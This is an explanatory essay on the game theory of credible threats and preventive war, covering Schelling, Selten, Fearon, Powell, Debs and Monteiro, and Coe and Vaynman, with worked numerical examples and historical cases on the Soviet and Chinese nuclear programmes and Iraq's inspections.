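# Credible commitments to restrain a rival's capability build-up

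## The problem and the basic game

A state or company in a strong position sometimes sees a rival start to build something that will weaken it, and tries to stop the work with a threat. A government may threaten to bomb a neighbour's unfinished reactor, or a firm may threaten a price war against a competitor that plans a new factory. Economists and political scientists have studied such threats since the 1950s, mostly with game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. The central difficulty is that a threat works only if the other side expects it to be carried out, but when the time comes, the side that made it often has good reasons not to carry it out. Much of the theory developed around nuclear weapons, and states and companies that build advanced AI now face the same difficulty.

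A *build-up* is any investment, such as in weapons, factories or computing power, that will later give its owner more power over others. The *rising actor* is the side whose capability is growing, and the *established actor* is the side that wants to stop the build-up.

A town has one hardware shop, and a newcomer is thinking of leasing the empty premises across the street. The shop's owner makes it known that if she opens, he will sell below cost until one of them closes. She first decides whether to sign the lease. If she signs, he then chooses between starting the price war and sharing the customers. By then his threat has failed to keep her out, so he only has to compare what he would lose in a price war with what he would lose to a competitor.

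Governments have faced the second decision with more at stake, and some have attacked while others have not. In the survey *Preventive War*, Rutgers University political scientist Levy cites Israel's strikes on an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 and on a Syrian facility in 2007. Levy also notes that the United States took no military action to stop first the Soviet Union and then China from acquiring nuclear weapons.

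### Threats, promises and early attacks

A *threat* is a declared intention to harm someone if they do, or fail to do, a certain thing. Most of this field starts from the work of the American economist Thomas Schelling, who separated easy threats from hard ones. In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), he observed that a country which says it will fight if invaded is only reporting its own incentives. The hard case is a threat its maker would rather not carry out, such as ramming a car that will not give way. A *credible threat* is one that its maker would still want to carry out, or could not avoid carrying out, after the other side defied it. A *commitment device* is a step taken in advance that removes the option of backing down or makes it less attractive.

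A *promise* commits its maker to treat the other party well, and it has the same problem. Schelling gives the example of a kidnapper who would like to release his prisoner. Both men want the release, but they may find no way, however hard they look, to bind the prisoner not to inform on his captor afterwards.

Threats also differ in their aim. *Deterrence* aims to keep an actor from starting something, and *compellence* (Schelling's coinage) aims to make it stop or undo something. Schelling explains the difference with cars in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of *Arms and Influence*. A driver who parks across a road deters, because he can sit there indefinitely and leave the decision to collide to whoever comes along. A driver who wants the parked car gone has to drive at it so fast that he can no longer stop, and the other driver has to notice in time. Compellence therefore needs a deadline.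 It also needs a stated amount, because a demand to "go back" doesn't specify how far. Build-ups take years, so the timing of a threat matters. An established actor that makes its threat before its rival starts building a factory can deter, but one that waits until the factory is half finished has to compel, which is usually harder.

Deterrence by punishment means threatening harm that outweighs what the rival would gain from the build-up. Deterrence by denial means making the build-up likely to fail or to bring no advantage.

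A *preventive attack* is made now to avoid facing a stronger rival later, while a *pre-emptive attack* is made because the attacker believes the rival is about to strike. The two are easy to confuse, partly because governments like to describe preventive attacks as pre-emptive. Levy distinguishes them by motive. Pre-emptors, he says, do not want war but feel they have no choice, whereas preventers want a war soon so as not to risk a worse one later. He keeps the term "preventive war" for military force used against an adverse shift in military power, so the shopkeeper's price war counts only by analogy, though it follows the same logic of "better now than later".

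### Reasoning backwards

The simplest useful model has two moves. First, the rising actor chooses whether to build. If it builds, the established actor either attacks or accepts the build-up. The numbers below are gains and losses relative to the status quo, and both sides know them. The last two columns show two established actors, one that would suffer large losses from attacking and one that would suffer fairly small ones.

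| Outcome | Rising actor | Established actor, attack expensive | Established actor, attack cheap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No build-up | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Build-up, accepted | 10 | −8 | −8 |
| Build-up, attacked | −6 | −12 | −5 |

The loss of 8 represents everything the established actor fears from a stronger rival. Levy's list includes weaker bargaining leverage, escalating demands and the risk of a war on worse terms. The cost of attacking covers the fighting, any retaliation, the chance that the strike fails or the rival soon rebuilds, and the damage to the attacker's standing at home and abroad.

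Solving the game starts with the last decision, when the rising actor has built and the established actor must attack or accept. If the established actor would lose 12 by attacking and 8 by accepting, it accepts. The rising actor can foresee this, so it compares 10 from building with 0 from not building, and builds. Earlier threats to attack, however frequent, make no difference because the established actor would not carry them out.

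Now suppose an attack is cheap. Faced with a finished build-up, the established actor loses 5 by attacking and 8 by accepting, so it attacks. The rising actor foresees a loss of 6, which is worse than 0, and never starts. The established actor pays nothing at all, since the attack it was ready to make never takes place. (This is awkward for historians. The threats that worked best leave the least evidence behind.)

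The threat is credible whenever *c*, the established actor's loss from attacking, is below 8. The harm to the rising actor does not affect the threat's credibility. Even if the rising actor would lose 60 from an attack instead of 6, an established actor that loses 12 by attacking will still accept the build-up, so the rising actor will still build.

The size of the harm starts to matter once the rising actor is unsure which established actor it faces. Let *p* be the probability it assigns to an attack. Building is then worth 10(1 − *p*) − 6*p*, or 10 − 16*p*, on average, which is positive when *p* is below 0.625. An uncertain threat can therefore deter building, but with these numbers the rising actor must think an attack clearly more likely than not. If being attacked were worth −60 to it instead of −6, the break-even probability would fall to 1 in 7. Schelling made the general point that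 a threat is too large only when its size makes people doubt it.

### Selten's requirement

Game theorists did not always require backward reasoning, even though it looks like common sense. In the 1950s, the standard solution for games without binding agreements was the *Nash equilibrium*, which the mathematician John Nash had proposed. It is a set of plans, one for each player, such that no player could do better by changing only its own plan.

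When attacking is worse for the established actor than accepting a build-up, the basic game has two Nash equilibria. In one, described above, the rising actor builds and the established actor accepts. In the other, the established actor plans to attack any build-up and the rising actor does not build. Neither actor has a reason to change its plan in this second equilibrium. The rising actor would get −6 instead of 0 if it built, and the established actor gets 0 whatever it plans, because there is no build-up to respond to. A threat can therefore prevent a build-up in a Nash equilibrium even if the established actor would not carry it out once the rising actor built.

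The German economist Reinhard Selten ruled out this second solution. He first set out his requirement in 1965: a plan must be optimal at every point where its owner might have to act on it, including points that play never reaches if everyone follows their plans. Economists call a set of plans that meets this requirement a *subgame-perfect equilibrium*. "Attack if they build" meets it when *c* is 5 but not when *c* is 12, because accepting the build-up is then better once the rival has built. In *Award ceremony speech*, presenting the 1994 economics prize to Selten, Nash and John Harsanyi, Mäler described the excluded threats and promises as empty, since their makers would have no interest in carrying them out.

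In *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games*, Selten (1975) conceded that his first definition left some difficulties about unreached parts of a game unsolved. He called his earlier use of the word "perfect" premature and offered a stricter definition. Both definitions give the same answer in a game as small as this one, where the second player sees exactly what the first has done.

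Selten had taken the underlying question, how people commit themselves to threats and promises at all, from Schelling. *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* (Myerson 2009) traces this debt to a remark in a 1964 paper by Selten. Myerson also explains that earlier theorists missed the problem because they routinely reduced a game to a single simultaneous choice of complete plans. This leaves out the order of events, which is needed to see that a threat is empty.

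### The use of having fewer options

Under Selten's test, an established actor with *c* at 12 can only accept, unless it changes the game before play begins, as Schelling argued it can. He summed up the idea in a line he later reprinted in *The Strategy of Conflict*: "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalled that the idea first came to him in graduate school, while he was reading reviews of the founding book of game theory, though he had not read the book itself. He then saw the idea at work all the time during five years in foreign-aid and military negotiations.

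Schelling's simplest illustration is a house sale. A house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the seller knows it, so the seller has no reason to believe the buyer's claim that he will not pay more than $16,000. Suppose the buyer makes an irrevocable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Buying at $17,000 would then leave him $2,000 behind instead of $3,000 ahead. The bet makes his claim true, and the seller can take $16,000 or lose the sale. Schelling admitted that the example was artificial and noted that the seller could defeat the commitment by paying the third party to release the buyer.

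The same trick works in the basic game. Suppose the established actor arranges, before the rising actor moves, to forfeit 5 if it ever accepts a build-up. Accepting would then leave it with −13 and attacking with −12, so it would attack. The rising actor sees this and does not build. Any forfeit above 4 would have the same effect. By making one of its own options worse, the established actor ends up with 0 instead of −8, without ever incurring the forfeit. Removing the option of accepting altogether would work equally well, just as an army removes the option of retreat by burning the bridge behind it. Schelling contrasted this with the American Defense Department's preference for having as many options as possible in a crisis. He thought some options are an embarrassment, because an opponent can see how tempting they will look later.

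In this version, the attack would hurt the established actor twice as much as its target (12 against 6), but the threat can still work. In an example of Schelling's, the owner of a new car can threaten to smash an old one and succeed if the other driver believes him.

The commitment has to be conditional, because if the established actor bound itself to attack whatever happened, the rising actor would have no reason to hold back. The established actor also has to make the commitment before the build-up is complete, and its rival has to know about it. Schelling thought the best defence against a threat was to do the forbidden thing before the threat was made. If the commitment comes too late or the rival does not hear of it, the established actor gains nothing and has committed itself to losing 12 when it could have lost 8. Both sides would then like to undo the commitment but may fail to,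 because each way of undoing it favours one of them.

### What the example leaves open

In the basic game, both actors see everything. In reality, a rising actor can hide its build-up, and an established actor cannot respond to what it has not noticed. Schelling advised tying threats to visible actions, even ones that are harmless in themselves, but this helps only if the rising actor cannot avoid those actions.

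The game also assumes that a rising actor that holds back will not be attacked, which is where the 0 comes from. A rising actor that expects an attack anyway may as well build, so a threat needs an accompanying assurance. As Schelling insisted, "one more step and I shoot" has to imply that standing still is safe.

The game also describes the actors only by numbers. They could be superpowers, neighbours, a large state and a small one, or two companies that cannot lawfully attack each other. These differ in what they would lose from an attack and in how they can bind themselves. A democratic government may be able to use public opinion to commit itself in a way that a dictatorship cannot, or the other way round. Schelling found it remarkable that people and nations have no simple, universal way to commit themselves. He concluded that who can do it, how, and whether the other side will understand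 it are mostly questions of fact about particular institutions.

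## Why a growing rival tempts others to strike early

The basic game leaves out bargaining. Even when the established actor would lose only 5 by attacking, the rising actor could build and hand over 4 of the 10 it gains. The established actor would then lose 4 instead of 5, and the rising actor would keep 6. States still go to war, so something must prevent such payments.

### Why a better deal exists

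Suppose two states dispute a prize worth 1. The stronger state would win a war with probability 0.8, and each side would lose 0.1 by fighting, whoever won. War is worth 0.7 to the stronger state and 0.1 to the weaker one. Any division that gives the stronger state between 0.7 and 0.9 leaves both better off, because they share the 0.2 that fighting would have destroyed. In *Rationalist explanations for war*, Fearon (1995) showed that such settlements exist under very broad conditions and asked why rational leaders sometimes fail to reach one.

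Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) starts from Fearon's three explanations for war. Each side may know its own strength and have reasons to misrepresent it, so that the other offers too little. The prize may be indivisible, such as a holy site. Or a deal may fail because no authority enforces agreements between states and one of them would later gain by breaking it. Powell drops indivisibility as a separate explanation. Two states could always draw lots for the prize, with odds that match their chances in a war, and avoid the losses of fighting. But the loser of the draw might refuse to hand the prize over, which is again a failure to commit.

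Powell also doubts that poor information explains every war. If it did, states would become less likely to fight as they learned more about each other. But Britain became more willing to fight Germany in 1939 as it grew surer of what Hitler wanted. A few days before the war, Foreign Secretary Lord Halifax wrote that he saw no way of accommodating Hitler if Hitler really meant to annex land in the East.

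### A promise that will not last

The commitment problem arises when the prize lasts more than one period and the balance of strength changes between periods. For now, we take the rival's growth as given, although real states choose their build-ups and may hide them.

Suppose there are two periods, with a prize worth 1 in each. If there is a war in the first period, the winner gets both prizes, and fighting lowers the established actor's payoff by 0.1. The established actor has a 0.8 chance of winning now, but a lower chance in the second period. If there is no war, the rising actor proposes how to divide each prize. In the second period, it will offer the established actor only as much as that actor could get by fighting then.

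| Value to the established actor | Chance falls to 0.2 | Chance falls to 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| War at once | 0.8 + 0.8 − 0.1 = 1.5 | 0.8 + 0.8 − 0.1 = 1.5 |
| Peace, first period | at most 1 | at most 1 |
| Peace, second period | 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 | 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 |
| Best credible peace | 1.1 | 1.6 |

If the established actor's chance of winning a war will fall to 0.2, it attacks, because war now brings it 1.5 and peace would bring only 1.1, even if the rising actor gave up the whole of the first prize. If the chance will fall only to 0.7, the rising actor can keep the peace by offering 0.9 now and 0.6 later, which together match the 1.5 from war.

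The attack at 0.2 is wasteful for both sides. Suppose the rising actor also loses 0.1 by fighting, so that it can expect 0.3 from a war in the first period. A division of 0.8 to 0.2 in both periods would give the established actor 1.6 and the rising actor 0.4, which is 0.1 more than each would get from war. But once the rising actor is strong, it has no reason to leave its rival 0.8 when 0.1 would be enough. It also can't make up the difference in advance, because the prize in the first period is only 1. The rising actor is like Schelling's kidnapped man, who would gladly bind himself to keep quiet but cannot. If an outside court could enforce the division, there would be no war, however fast the rising actor grew.

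### How large and how fast

Under Powell's general condition, no credible division can prevent war if the amount the rising actor could secure by fighting grows from one period to the next by more than the bargaining surplus. That surplus is the total value at stake minus what the two sides could secure by fighting now.

In the example, the rising actor could secure 0.3 by fighting in the first period and 0.7 by fighting in the second. This increase of 0.4 exceeds the surplus of 0.2 (2 − 1.5 − 0.3), so the condition holds. It holds whenever the established actor's chance of winning will fall below 0.4. If that chance will fall to between 0.4 and 0.6, the outcome depends on who makes the offers. If the rising actor makes them, it will keep everything peace saves in the second period, and the established actor attacks because it foresees this.

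Fearon's model has no last period. In Powell's version of it, war destroys a fraction *d* of everything at stake, and the rising actor's chance of winning increases once, by Δ. If both sides care about the future almost as much as the present, the established actor attacks whenever Δ(1 − *d*) is greater than *d*. If war destroys a tenth of the value, an increase of about 0.11 is enough. If it destroys a quarter, the increase has to exceed one third. If it destroys half, the established actor never attacks to prevent the rise, because a probability cannot increase by more than 1.

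Powell finds the same mechanism in two situations where neither side is building anything. When striking first brings a large advantage, a state that keeps negotiating gives its rival the chance to strike first, which weakens the state's position just as a rival's new weapons would. A concession can have the same effect, since a state that gives up a mountain pass, for example, finds the next demand harder to resist. Concessions that each change the balance only slightly lead to more concessions rather than war, but one that changes it abruptly can make fighting the better choice. Levy makes the related point that a limited shift in power from a build-up is most likely to trigger an attack when it crosses an important military threshold. The clearest example is the acquisition of nuclear weapons.

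Powell's condition covers only the shift in power from one period to the next. The game theorist Colin Krainin later showed that a slow shift can also cause war if it continues for long enough. Suppose two actors compete for a prize worth 1 in each of ten periods, and a war would reduce each side's total payoff by 0.7. The rising actor's chance of winning a war is 0.2 now and grows by 0.1 per period. This time, the established actor gets the best terms that its rival could credibly accept.

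- Fighting at once brings the established actor 0.8 × 10 − 0.7, or 7.3.
- If the growth stopped after one step, at 0.3, the rising actor could insist on 0.3 × 9 − 0.7, or 2, over the other nine periods. That leaves up to 8 for the established actor, which therefore does not fight.
- If the growth continues, the rising actor's chance reaches 0.6 in the fifth period, and it can then insist on 0.6 × 6 − 0.7, or 2.9. Even if the established actor had received every prize until then, it would end up with no more than 7.1.

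Since 7.1 is less than 7.3, the established actor attacks in the first period, although the next step alone would not have given it a reason to. Gradual growth can therefore provoke an attack even if no single year of it looks alarming.

*War Is in the Error Term* objects that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining an individual war is much like explaining why a coin came up heads. If so, no single case can confirm or refute the theory. Government records can still show whether officials weighed the factors in the model. Twice after 1945, American officials discussed attacking a rival before it acquired nuclear weapons or built a large arsenal, and both times the United States held back.

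### The Soviet bomb, 1945 to 1954

Until 1949, only the United States had atomic bombs. A large shift in power was coming, so the model seems at first to predict an American attack. According to the historian Gentile, the idea of striking first became widespread in American military thinking, although leaders often argued for it cryptically because it went against a powerful national ideal. In August 1950, a year after the first Soviet test, Navy Secretary Francis Matthews publicly favoured a war for the sake of peace, and the government disowned his remarks.

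The American atomic monopoly was worth less than it seemed. In 1948 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, set up a committee to examine what an atomic air offensive could achieve. According to the historian Holloway, the committee reported in May 1949 that atomic attacks on seventy Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union, and the chiefs approved an emergency war plan based on that assumption. In the two-period example, lowering the established actor's present chance of winning from 0.8 to 0.5 reduces the value of war from 1.5 to 0.9. If the established actor can keep the whole first prize in peace, it then has no reason to attack, however far its chance of winning will fall later.

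The timing was also wrong for an early strike. The United States decided on a large rearmament in late 1950, and it took two full years to change the military balance. A state that will soon grow stronger has a reason to wait, even if it expects to decline in the long run. Secretary of State Dean Acheson, whom General Omar Bradley later called an "uncompromising hawk", may have wanted a much tougher policy once the forces were ready, but by then the Truman administration was about to leave office.

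President Eisenhower considered a different argument for war in a 1953 letter that Powell quotes. He accepted that the United States could deter a Soviet attack, but thought that paying for deterrence indefinitely might drive the country either to war or into some form of dictatorship. He asked whether duty to future generations might then require starting the war at the most favourable moment. Powell treats this as a separate cause of war. A state that has to spend heavily in every period to hold off a rival may prefer a single costly war followed by lasting savings, even if its chance of winning is not falling.

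Eisenhower did not act on this reasoning. His administration cut military spending, and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, opposed an aggressive policy. By the end of 1954 the government had settled for an essentially defensive strategy.

Doubtful success and bad timing explain much of this restraint, and the model includes both. It explains the embarrassment surrounding the subject less well. Officials who considered preventive war merely unwise would have had little reason to be cryptic about it. (The government may also have disowned Matthews for practical reasons, such as not wanting to frighten its allies.) One can add moral reluctance to the model as another reason not to attack, but without an independent way to measure that reluctance, the model will fit any refusal.

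### China's bomb, 1961 to 1964

The records on China are much fuller. In *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000), Burr and Richelson used declassified documents to reconstruct what the Kennedy and Johnson administrations considered doing about China's nuclear program. One adviser recalled that Kennedy expected a Chinese nuclear test to be the worst event of the 1960s. In January 1963 his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, told the director of the CIA that Kennedy thought a nuclear China would be intolerable.

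That April the Joint Chiefs listed ways to coerce China into signing a nuclear test ban, including a blockade, sabotage or invasion by the Chinese Nationalists on Taiwan, conventional bombing, and the use of a tactical nuclear weapon. General Curtis LeMay, their acting chairman, nevertheless called overt force unrealistic, because even if China signed under pressure, nothing guaranteed that it would comply. An attack could destroy buildings but would not solve this commitment problem. LeMay also warned of retaliation and escalation, and thought that Soviet cooperation might determine whether an attack led to a wider war or a quick Chinese retreat.

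In July 1963 Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against the Chinese nuclear programme or accept American action. Khrushchev was not interested, and said that nuclear weapons would make China more restrained. In September Kennedy discussed a commando raid with Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's leader, and asked whether 300 to 500 men could really fly that far inland without being shot down. A CIA-backed landing at Cuba's Bay of Pigs had failed two years earlier, and Kennedy did not want another plan based on hope.

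Meanwhile Robert Johnson, a planner at the State Department, studied the likely effects of a Chinese bomb and concluded in October 1963 that it would not alter "the real relations of power" among the major states or the military balance in Asia. American weapons could reach China, while Chinese weapons could not reach the United States, so China would use its bomb mainly to deter attacks on its own territory. In the two-period example, this corresponds to a fall from 0.8 to 0.7 rather than to 0.2. Robert Komer, who worked for Bundy, told him that the United States had less incentive to attack if China was going to remain "basically cautious". Bundy thought the political consequences would be far greater than the State Department supposed, and he remained attracted to force. Their disagreement fits the model, in which a larger expected shift in power increases the incentive to attack.

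Doubts about what an attack could achieve were also a reason not to strike. In December 1963 the Joint Chiefs completed a plan for conventional bombing that required a large number of sorties, and they proposed studying a nuclear attack on the same sites. In April 1964 Johnson estimated that destroying the known facilities would delay China by perhaps four or five years. China would probably rebuild underground, with stronger air defences, and might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases.

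The two-period example assumed that a war settles both periods. If the rival has rebuilt by the second period, an attack brings the established actor only 0.7 (0.8 − 0.1) in the first period and 0.1 in the second, a total of 0.8. The best credible peace was worth 1.1, so even a fall from 0.8 to 0.2 no longer justifies attacking.

Johnson also warned that the United States might not have found all the targets, and he was right. American intelligence expected the first Chinese bomb to use plutonium from a suspected reactor at Baotou, but China was making highly enriched uranium at Lanzhou. A raid on Baotou alone would have left the Lanzhou plant intact. Johnson himself described that plant as unfinished and perhaps impossible to finish, but by mid-January 1964 it had produced its first satisfactory material.

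On 15 September 1964, President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers recommended letting China test a nuclear device rather than taking "unprovoked unilateral U.S. military action", and he approved the same day. They left open attacking China's nuclear facilities if fighting broke out for other reasons, or acting jointly with the Soviet Union. Ten days later, national security adviser McGeorge Bundy raised the subject with the Soviet ambassador, who took a Chinese bomb for granted. China tested its first device on 16 October.

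A modest shift, a short delay and a risk of retaliation are enough to explain the refusal without moral scruples. But the word "unprovoked" suggests another reason, because a purely military calculation would not distinguish between a provoked and an unprovoked strike on the same buildings. Robert Johnson had warned that critics would accuse the United States of racism for singling out China, and that world opinion would more readily accept an attack as a response to Chinese aggression.

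President Johnson also faced an election in November, in which he was running as the peace candidate against the hawkish Barry Goldwater, and he wanted to keep China out of the Vietnam War. In one model in Powell's article, a ruling faction starts a war because victory would help it stay in power, whereas Johnson had political reasons to avoid one. Burr and Richelson think it is impossible to tell how much the election influenced him, since he approved the approach to the Soviet ambassador mid-campaign.

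During these discussions, the United States never turned its plans into a clear threat. Kennedy said at a press conference in August 1963 that he would like to take "some steps" to make a nuclear China less likely, but did not say which. In September 1964 William Bundy, an assistant secretary of state, suggested that the secretary of state might hint at preventive action in a speech. Robert Johnson objected that a warning would help China foil an attack, stir fears of war abroad and give Beijing a justification for its programme. Secrecy would have helped an attack succeed, but it also meant that the prospect of an attack could do little to deter China.

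## When the prospect of attack stops a build-up

China's leaders chose to build a bomb, but the two-period example left out such choices and let the rising actor grow stronger whatever anybody did. A government has to order a weapons programme, pay for it and wait years for the result, and a rival that knows about it can attack in the meantime. In *Known Unknowns*, Debs and Monteiro (2013) rebuilt the power-shift model around the decision to build and reached a very different conclusion about when wars occur.

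### Building in plain view

If the established actor notices every build-up as soon as it starts, and would rather attack than accept it, the basic game applies and the rising actor never builds. The political scientist Kocher concludes in *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* that the inability to promise restraint never causes a war when power comes from investments that everyone can see and that take time to pay off. In the two-period example, a fall in the established actor's chance of winning from 0.8 to 0.2 led to war. If the rising actor can only cause that fall through its own visible efforts, a potential fall of the same size leads to peace, because it makes the threat of attack more believable.

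As in the basic game, the threat works only if the established actor would be worse off accepting the build-up than attacking. *What Caused the Iraq War?* (Debs and Monteiro, 2013) uses this condition to explain why the United States invaded Iraq, which turned out to have no nuclear weapons programme, but not North Korea, which had one. North Korea could have answered an attack with heavy conventional fire on American allies. A North Korean bomb would also have changed relatively little, because the United States already had few good military options against the country.

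Kocher applied the argument to a Chinese navy able to operate worldwide. He expected the United States to be able to deter China from building one, because such a fleet takes decades to build and is hard to hide. That would give the United States a chance to attack, but for deterrence to work it would also have to prefer a war with China to living with the fleet.

### Building in secret

In the example below, the established actor misses some build-ups. Building reduces the rising actor's result by 1, and a build-up that survives adds 10. An attack reduces the rising actor's result by 6 and the established actor's by 2. If the established actor accepts a build-up, it loses 10. The first number in each cell is the rising actor's result.

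| | Established actor attacks | Established actor does not attack |
|---|---|---|
| Rising actor builds | −7, −2 | 9, −10 |
| Rising actor does not build | −6, −2 | 0, 0 |

Let *s* be the probability that the established actor notices a build-up under way. As in Debs and Monteiro's model, it never sees one that isn't there. When it notices a build-up, it attacks, because losing 2 is better than losing 10.

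If the established actor never attacks without evidence, building brings 9 with probability 1 − *s* and −7 with probability *s*, or 9 − 16*s* on average. This is zero or less once *s* reaches 9/16. At that level of detection nobody builds and nobody attacks, even though the established actor would miss almost half of all build-ups.

At *s* = 1/2, building would be worth 1 on average, and no predictable pair of plans is stable. If the rising actor never built, the established actor would have no reason to attack without evidence, and the rising actor would then do better to build. If the rising actor always built, the established actor would always attack, and the rising actor would then do better not to build. In the only equilibrium, each side acts with probabilities that leave the other indifferent between its two options. This requires only that neither government can tell what the other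 will decide, not that either deliberately randomizes. The probability of building is *q*, and the probability of an attack without evidence is *a*.

- The rising actor gets ½(−7) + ½[−7*a* + 9(1 − *a*)], or 1 − 8*a*, from building, and −6*a* from not building. These are equal when *a* is 1/2.
- When the established actor has seen nothing, the chance that it has missed a build-up is (*q*/2) / (1 − *q*/2). Holding back costs it 10 times that chance, and attacking costs it 2. These are equal when the chance is 1/5, which makes *q* equal to 1/3.

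In twelve plays of the game, the rising actor builds four times on average. The established actor notices two of these build-ups and attacks both times. It misses the other two, but attacks in one of those cases anyway. In the remaining eight plays the rising actor builds nothing, and the established actor attacks four times. So a third of all plays end in an attack on a rising actor that has built nothing, and four of every seven attacks are mistakes. The established actor makes these mistakes even though it reads the evidence correctly. It knows that the chance of a hidden build-up is only one in five, but given the losses assumed here, that is high enough to justify an attack.

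Better detection reduces the number of mistakes. If the established actor noticed only a quarter of build-ups (*s* = 1/4), it would attack innocent rivals in five plays out of eight. Debs and Monteiro prove that, in general, preventive wars become rarer as detection improves, and a smaller share of them are mistaken. But the rising actor builds slightly more often at *s* = 1/2 (a third of the time) than at *s* = 1/4 (a quarter), because the established actor trusts a clean report more and is therefore less likely to attack a build-up it hasn't detected. The rising actor stops building altogether only when *s* reaches 9/16.

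The harm of 6 is an addition to their model, in which a target that builds and is attacked loses only its investment. In their version, nobody builds if (1 − *s*) times the gain is no more than the cost of building. With a gain of 10 and a cost of 1, the established actor would have to notice nine build-ups in ten. The extra harm lowers this to nine in sixteen, so a state with poor intelligence can partly compensate with a heavier punishment.

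Debs and Monteiro examine whether the established actor could pay its rival not to build, using a version of the game that has no last period. They find that such deals can fail even when both sides care a great deal about the future. The payment has to be large enough to make secret building unattractive, but each increase makes an attack more tempting for the established actor, since an attack stops the building for a time without any payment.

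### Better attacks and more mistakes

In Debs and Monteiro's longer game, a state that is better at destroying weapons programmes attacks without evidence in more situations. An attack keeps the target from building for a certain number of periods, and raising that number makes attacks without evidence worthwhile where they were not before. Where such attacks already occurred, a larger share of them hit innocent targets.

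In the example, suppose the established actor had to repeat its attack to achieve the same result, at a total cost of 5. It would then attack without evidence only if it thought a hidden build-up was at least 50% likely. The rising actor would build two times in three, and one attack in four would be a mistake. When one attack at a cost of 2 is enough, the rising actor builds only one time in three. But the established actor still attacks after half of all clean reports, because attacking less often would make building profitable again. More of those reports are now true, so more of the attacks made without evidence hit a rising actor that has not built. The share of all attacks that are mistakes therefore rises from one in four to four in seven.

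*When Deterrence Fails* (Schram 2020) reports a similar finding from a 2016 model by the political scientists Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe, in which a state that gets better at preventive attacks may make more of them. The time the rival's programme takes is also uncertain in this model, so the established actor has to estimate both whether its rival is building and how close it is to success.

A small calculation shows how much can depend on that estimate. Suppose that waiting a year gives the established actor a 40% chance of learning that it need not attack. Let λ be the chance that the rival finishes within the year, which would mean a loss of 10 for the established actor. In all other cases the established actor attacks after a year, with a loss of 2. The expected loss from waiting is then 10λ + 2(0.6 − λ), or 1.2 + 8λ, which is less than the loss of 2 from attacking now only if λ is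 below 0.1. An estimate of 5% is therefore a reason to wait and an estimate of 15% is a reason to attack, but few intelligence services could tell those two probabilities apart.

### The price of letting inspectors in

At *s* = 1/2, the established actor loses 2 on average and the rising actor loses 3. Both would lose nothing if better detection raised *s* to 9/16, so a rising actor with nothing to hide should want to invite inspectors. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why states rarely do, since a state can always prove that it is not arming by giving its rival enough access.

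Their answer is that inspectors learn more than whether the rival is complying. A visit to a military base may establish that it holds no forbidden weapons and also show how best to attack it. Inspection teams may include spies who recruit informants, prepare a coup or record the positions of targets. Suppose inspections raise *s* to 3/4, but what the inspectors learn turns the established actor's loss of 2 from an attack into a gain of 1. It will then attack even if it knows that its rival has built nothing. The rising actor loses 6 if it admits inspectors and an average of 3 if it doesn't, so it refuses them. Here it is the established actor that cannot make a believable promise, because it cannot commit to not using what its inspectors learned.

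An arms control deal therefore needs inspections that reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the established actor would rather attack than keep the deal. Coe and Vaynman show that sometimes no level of inspection meets both requirements. The more the established actor learns, the more it could gain by fighting, and the less it is willing to offer for a deal. The rising actor then has less reason to comply, so inspections have to reveal even more to deter cheating. Suppose a year of secret work uses resources worth 0.1 and has a one in ten chance of producing a weapon worth 10, so that cheating is worth 0.9 on average, before counting any loss of the deal's benefits. If those benefits are worth 3, and end when the rising actor succeeds or is caught, inspectors have to catch at least two in nine of the unsuccessful attempts to deter cheating. If the benefits are worth only 1,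 they have to catch at least eight in nine.

Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off between transparency and security in the arms talks between the world wars. Britain resisted inspections because they would have exposed its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them because it could not otherwise be sure that Germany remained weaker. The powers did manage to limit large warships, which spies could count without permission. During the Cold War, too, most agreements covered weapons that each superpower could monitor from outside. The trade-off is worse for technologies that an army uses everywhere, because inspectors have to see more of the army.

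### Iraq, 1991 to 2003

In the 1980s Iraq worked secretly on enriching uranium while the International Atomic Energy Agency was inspecting its declared reactors. The extent of this work surprised the United States after the Gulf War of 1991. In April 1991 the UN Security Council banned Iraq from having nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, sent inspectors, and made the lifting of economic sanctions depend on cooperation with them.

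*Sanctions with Inspectors*, a study that draws on captured recordings of Saddam Hussein's meetings, finds that he first ordered work on uranium centrifuges to resume, then changed course and had his stocks destroyed in secret, along with evidence that they had existed. His son-in-law Hussein Kamel had advised declaring only what the inspectors already knew. When Kamel defected in 1995, Iraq made further admissions to match what he might have revealed. This way of disarming was disastrous because every new admission showed that earlier declarations had been false, and Iraq had destroyed evidence that could have shown there was nothing left to find. Outsiders therefore found it difficult to tell whether Iraq had scrapped a programme or was hiding it.

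Scholars still disagree about why Saddam kept up the ambiguity. According to one account, he wanted Iran and his own Shia population to believe that he might still have the weapons. *Sanctions with Inspectors* finds no new evidence for this in the Iraqi records. It does find evidence that officials feared each confession would bring more punishment and leave Iraq's defenders at the United Nations with fewer arguments. In August 1991 Saddam complained to his advisers that he had given up everything and not received even a piece of bread in return.

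Coe and Vaynman put more weight on what inspectors might learn, arguing that Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use the results to try to overthrow Saddam. The fear was reasonable. A list of former weapons sites could be used to choose bombing targets, the inspectors asked to enter buildings that belonged to Saddam's personal security apparatus, and by 1998 the American government was openly seeking his removal. After his capture, Saddam told an FBI interviewer that he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weaknesses than about the American reaction. This does not amount to a confession that he was bluffing about weapons, because he could have hidden Iraq's weaknesses without pretending to have a bomb. A prisoner's account of his own motives is also poor evidence unless other records support it.

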